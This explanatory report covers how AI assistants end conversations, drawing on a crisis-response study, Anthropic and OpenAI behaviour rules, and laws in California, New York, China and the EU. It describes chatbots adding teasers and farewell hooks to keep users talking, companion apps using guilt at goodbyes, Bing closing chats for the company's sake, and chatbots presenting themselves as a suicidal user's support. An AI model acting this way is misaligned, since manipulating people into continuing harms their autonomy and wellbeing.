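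A company could let users decide in advance whether and when they want a reminder to stop. If a user says "Tell me to stop at eleven," the reminder is mostly not paternalistic, because the assistant is following the user's own instruction. The assistant also doesn't have to guess the user's bedtime. Compulsive users who never set a limit would still need some other help.

### When an assistant closes the conversation

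Closing a conversation goes further than suggesting a break, because the user can no longer reply. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat could do this, and that users complained it did so too often. The paper suggests that Microsoft probably used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. If so, Bing often ended conversations to protect Microsoft, to the detriment of users.

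Claude has a narrower ability to end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes it as a response to persistent abuse or harmful requests, developed mainly in case the models' own welfare matters. Protecting a user who can't stop is a different reason to end a conversation. That user may have done nothing wrong, whereas an abusive user has had plenty of warning by the time Claude ends the conversation.

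Closing a single chat also does little to stop compulsive use. After Claude ends one, the user can start another immediately, as eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* points out. A new chat might help if a long one has been reinforcing a delusion, because it doesn't begin with hundreds of messages that treat the delusion as true. That benefit could disappear if the assistant remembers earlier chats. Blocking the user altogether would be harder to get around, but it could also cause harm. The study of teenagers warns that sudden restrictions can feel like the death of a companion.

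### When the user is in crisis

The greatest danger of letting an assistant end conversations is that it might leave someone who is thinking about suicide. Anthropic says it has instructed Claude not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk. But an assistant can stay in the conversation and still reply badly.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused recommendations to seek help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, but they differed widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

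After users refused outside help, all but the three chatbots that kept recommending it the longest offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5 percent of their replies. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (correlation −0.80). When one simulated user turned down a crisis line in favour of more conversation, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also checked whether the user was safe but didn't mention any other source of help.

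That line shows why a single rule for endings won't work. After a question about oven temperatures, it would be an absurd way to keep the user talking. For someone in danger, it may be the right thing to say, because an abrupt ending could confirm their belief that nobody wants to listen. It becomes a problem if the chatbot replaces people who could help in person.

Repeating a crisis number doesn't solve this either. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies, compared with 90.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These chatbots were good at keeping the conversation open, but of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, just 2.0 percent asked what was stopping them, which is what a person trained in suicide prevention would ask next.

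In a better reply, the assistant would continue the conversation and ask whether the user is safe now and why they don't want to call. If they are afraid of what a helpline might do, the assistant can explain what usually happens. If they can't face a phone call, the assistant can help them write a message to someone they trust. The conversation can end once that person is with them.

This advice is based more on clinical practice than on trials with chatbots. The user in the study followed a fixed script, and the researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety features that an app may add. They measured only what the chatbots wrote. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested which way of continuing makes a real person more likely to seek help.

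## Company rules and laws on ending conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules under which their assistants should accept a user's goodbye. Lawmakers have mostly focused on how long people talk to companion chatbots and whether they know they are talking to a machine. Teasers at the end of ordinary answers fall mainly under company rules, which the companies can change at any time.

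### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic published it on January 21, 2026, and uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friend does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

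Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This standard is close to the reflective preference test for follow-up offers, but it doesn't specify how many offers are too many.

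In April 2026, Willison noticed a new rule in the system prompt for Anthropic's apps. When a user is ready to end a conversation, Claude should not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn". He took the rule as an attempt to make Claude less pushy.

The rule was still in the prompt for Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language documentation page, reproduces that prompt in English. The rule comes at the end of a section on refusing requests, so Anthropic may have been thinking partly of users who leave after Claude turns them down. A section on wellbeing goes further, stating that Claude never asks people to keep talking to it or encourages them to continue engaging, and that it avoids repeating that it is willing to talk.

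The same prompt limits Claude to one question per response and instructs it to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. Claude can therefore guess the oven temperature and then ask about the fan, but giving the temperatures both with and without the fan also follows the rule and is safer.

Some of these instructions were gone by September. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the Fable 5 prompt with its successor for Fable 5.1. It includes an AI-written summary of the changes, which lists among the deletions the rules against inviting continued conversation and against repeating a willingness to talk. The summary doesn't mention the goodbye rule, but it covers only the most interesting changes.

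Deleting an instruction may not change what Claude does, because training may already have taught it the same behaviour. The new prompt's instruction to answer briefly, with a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests more, could have a larger effect. Brief answers suit quick questions, but people who wanted the detail will have to send another message to get it.

Willison also tried an example from the new prompt, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. In the example, Claude declines to draw Sonic and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. The real Claude gave almost the same reply, but added a question that the example didn't have, asking whether it should add the child's name or age or change the colours. The offer is reasonable, and a single reply can't show how often Claude makes them.

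### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of intended behaviour. The October 27 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes sample replies labelled as compliant or as violations.

OpenAI says that when a user writes "Talk to you later!", the assistant should say goodbye too. It labels the reply "Is there anything else I can help you with?" a violation in that case, calling it "oblivious to user intent". If the user only says thank you, almost the same question is compliant, and replying "Talk to you later!" is a violation because it ends the conversation too soon. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to finish with "Enjoy!" when the user hasn't signalled that they are leaving.

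When the assistant guesses wrong, treating "OK, thanks" as a goodbye would do less harm than assuming the user wants to continue. A plain "You're welcome" avoids both mistakes because it leaves the conversation open without giving the user a question to answer.

OpenAI wants the assistant to ask relevant, specific questions that help it tailor the conversation to the user's goals, and "not merely to keep the conversation going". Elsewhere it tells the assistant to avoid unnecessary clarifying questions. Yet many of the compliant replies invite another message:

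- A user marvels at how planets keep circling the sun. The compliant reply explains orbits, then asks which astronomical phenomena the user has been thinking about lately.
- A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The assistant says yes and asks if they have anything special planned.
- A user asks how apps agree on encryption keys. The assistant explains, then asks whether they have ever looked at network traffic with a tool called Wireshark.

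In the encryption example, one of the violations ends with "Would you like me to outline the steps?" OpenAI faults that reply for its dry tone, not for the offer. But the offer is easier to defend than the Wireshark question, because the user had asked how the process works. If OpenAI trained a model on pairs like this one, the model could learn that a good explanation ends with an open question about the user. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the principles in the Model Spec, but it may not train them on the examples.

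Companies that build on OpenAI's models can override some of these rules. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Developers and users can override a "user" rule with explicit instructions, but nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. The rules on goodbyes and questions are at the user level, so a shop could tell its assistant to end every reply with a suggestion.

OpenAI's rule "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. It is a root rule, so a companion app couldn't override it to make the model plead "I exist solely for you" when someone leaves. The rule is harder to apply to "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which relies on curiosity and could come from an assistant the user barely knows.

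Two other rules could cover teasers. A root rule forbids the assistant to pursue its own goals, including revenue for OpenAI, but a teaser from a trained habit needn't involve any goal. A user-level honesty rule is more useful. Under it, the assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Withholding the fan setting would break that rule, but withholding oven trivia probably wouldn't.

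The ChatGPT teasers of March 2026 appeared despite these rules. OpenAI says its only Model Spec update between October 2025 and that March added principles for teenagers and made minor edits. So ChatGPT was offering to reveal "one strange trick" while OpenAI's rules discouraged questions that merely prolong a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

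### The October 2026 reorganisation

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "Be curious" section was gone. The planet and encryption examples came from that section, so its removal may have reduced the encouragement to end with an open question.

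The old rules on goodbyes and closing questions were also part of the style guidance. If OpenAI deleted them with the rest, ChatGPT's handling of goodbyes now depends on broader values such as faithfulness to human intent. Those values should be enough for "Talk to you later!", which states an intention clearly, but they help less with "OK, thanks", where the intention is less clear. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

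One new passage distinguishes what people want now from what they would want on reflection, and criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond with more information or more careful thought, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Under this guidance, ChatGPT could mention the time in a chat at one in the morning, but it couldn't end the chat on the grounds that it expects the user to regret staying up.

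Cornelißen also describes a new memory rule that the model shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Someone who is tired of offers at the end of replies may therefore need to write "in every chat" when asking ChatGPT to stop making them.

### What the rules allow

The table applies Anthropic's June 2026 prompt and OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec to the six endings. Neither company uses these categories, so several entries are interpretations.

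| Ending | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stop | Allowed | Allowed, but without "Enjoy!" or another sign-off unless the user is leaving |
| Clarifying question | One per reply, after trying to answer | Allowed if the question isn't trivial |
| Follow-up offer | Probably allowed, but not once the user is ready to leave | Allowed, and included in some compliant replies |
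| Open question about the user | Allowed if it doesn't urge the user to keep talking | Often encouraged, if it is relevant to the user |
| Teaser | Probably forbidden as encouragement to continue | Forbidden if it deliberately withholds something important |
| Farewell hook | Forbidden | Forbidden by default, and guilt may also break a root rule |

The companies differ most on emotional support. When a user says they feel lonely, OpenAI approves of the assistant saying "I'm here if you'd like to talk", but not of it saying that talking to the user makes it happy. In its June prompt, Anthropic would allow the first line once, but tells Claude not to keep repeating it. In the crisis study by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", which seems to go against that advice, though it didn't have the app's instructions.

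### Break reminders, switches and closed chats

Some product features affect how long a conversation lasts, regardless of what the model writes. During long sessions, ChatGPT shows break reminders, which OpenAI says help to keep use "intentional and balanced". The user can dismiss a reminder and continue. Reminders don't change the model's reply, so a user could see a suggestion to take a break directly above a teaser.

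In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a notification that appears after an hour of continuous use. In November 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This also removes farewell hooks for those users, because they can no longer have the chats in which the hooks would appear.

When the TechRadar writer changed a ChatGPT setting that seemed to turn off follow-up suggestions, the closing offers continued. The setting probably controls the clickable suggestions that the app displays, not the text that the model writes. People who want to stop both may have to change the setting and also write an instruction against closing offers.

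A feature can also reduce the number of turns by showing the user the assistant's assumptions. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can present a plan before it finishes its answer, so the user can correct the model while it works. OpenAI says this produces a result closer to what the user needs "without additional turns". For a long task, the plan could replace several clarifying questions, though the user has to be watching when it appears.

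In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end a conversation, mainly for cases of abuse. Anthropic tells Claude to use it only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user explicitly asks it to end the chat. The user can't send more messages in the closed chat, but can edit an earlier one and try again.

In Anthropic's demonstration, a user asks Claude to end the chat, and Claude asks whether the user understands that this is permanent. The request to stop leads to an extra turn, but the question is justified because Claude can't reopen the chat, and anyone in a hurry can close the window.

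Claude seems to rarely use the feature that lets it end conversations. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports an attempt to provoke Claude, but Claude kept chatting. This is only one attempt, though it fits Anthropic's statement that the feature is for extreme cases.

The published instructions for this feature have also changed. The June prompt included an instruction to give an abusive user one warning before ending the chat. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains nothing about the feature, but Claude still explained the rules when Willison asked about them, and said they came from another set of instructions that the app adds after the main prompt. Models can invent such explanations, but Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts of the prompt unpublished. If so, outsiders can't be sure which instructions about ending chats Claude receives,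 even if they read every published version.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT might fit the definition because many people use it for companionship, even though most use it for practical tasks.

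If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators don't have to remind adults to take breaks. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

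New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It applies to users of all ages and requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The notice must say that the user isn't communicating with a human, but needn't suggest a break. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

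Under New York's law, a system counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, holds an ongoing dialogue about personal matters, and asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Such questions are a type of conversation-extending move. "How did you feel when your cake collapsed?" might qualify, but "What are you baking, and who is it for?" probably isn't emotional enough. These questions help determine whether the law applies, but the law doesn't restrict them.

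Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, lists manipulative techniques that operators must prevent with minors, including simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation. That describes several of the farewell hooks that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but not obviously the most effective one, "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

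**China.** On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. These services would have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. Companionship services would also have to offer an easy way to leave. If a user pressed a button or typed a keyword to leave, the service would have to stop promptly and couldn't obstruct them. Of these laws and proposals, the draft comes closest to a general right to leave, since it applies to adults and covers any kind of obstruction.

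**European Union.** The AI Act covers general assistants as well as companions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

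The oven teaser might meet the first two conditions, since the cook doesn't know what the assistant is holding back and might not have sent another message otherwise. But one more message about an oven is very unlikely to cause significant harm. A stronger case would involve someone in a mental health crisis whom an AI companion repeatedly persuaded not to log off.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on dark patterns and addictive design. The act could cover closing lines without requiring proof of significant harm, depending on how it defines those practices.

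| Law or proposal | Addresses a goodbye? | Addresses time? | Covers an ordinary teaser in a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Break reminder every three hours, for known minors | No |
| New York companion law | No | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | Yes, if the chatbot uses guilt or loneliness on a minor | Repeated notices that the chatbot is AI | No |
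| China's December 2025 draft | Yes, the service must let the user leave | Reminder after two hours | No, unless the service is human-like and emotional |
| EU AI Act | Only if the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | No | Only in the same extreme cases |

### What a reminder can reach

The three-hour rules apply to few conversations. Even the heaviest user in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Someone who has twelve fifteen-minute chats in a day spends three hours chatting but may never see a reminder, depending on how the operator defines a continuing interaction. A rule based on total daily use would cover that person, but it would also interrupt people who use an assistant all day for work.

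Farewell hooks can also prolong conversations without triggering a time limit. Even the strongest one De Freitas and colleagues tested added less than a minute and a half, so an app could use it at every goodbye and still comply with a three-hour rule.

A reminder has at least a chance of working in very long sessions. In XiaoIce's longest session, which lasted more than 29 hours, a three-hour rule would have produced nine reminders. The ninth may not have worked any better than the first, since people learn to dismiss messages they see repeatedly. A company could test whether reminders work by showing them to a random half of its adult users and measuring how soon they stopped, whether they started another chat, and whether they were glad of the interruption the next day. Counting how many people press the button to take a break wouldn't be enough, because some of them would have stopped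 anyway.

As introduced in January 2025, California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. It would have covered teasers in companion apps, but it might also have covered useful follow-up offers, since they encourage a response too. A narrower rule could forbid an assistant to withhold part of an answer to get another message, while still allowing useful offers, such as one to convert the rest of a recipe.
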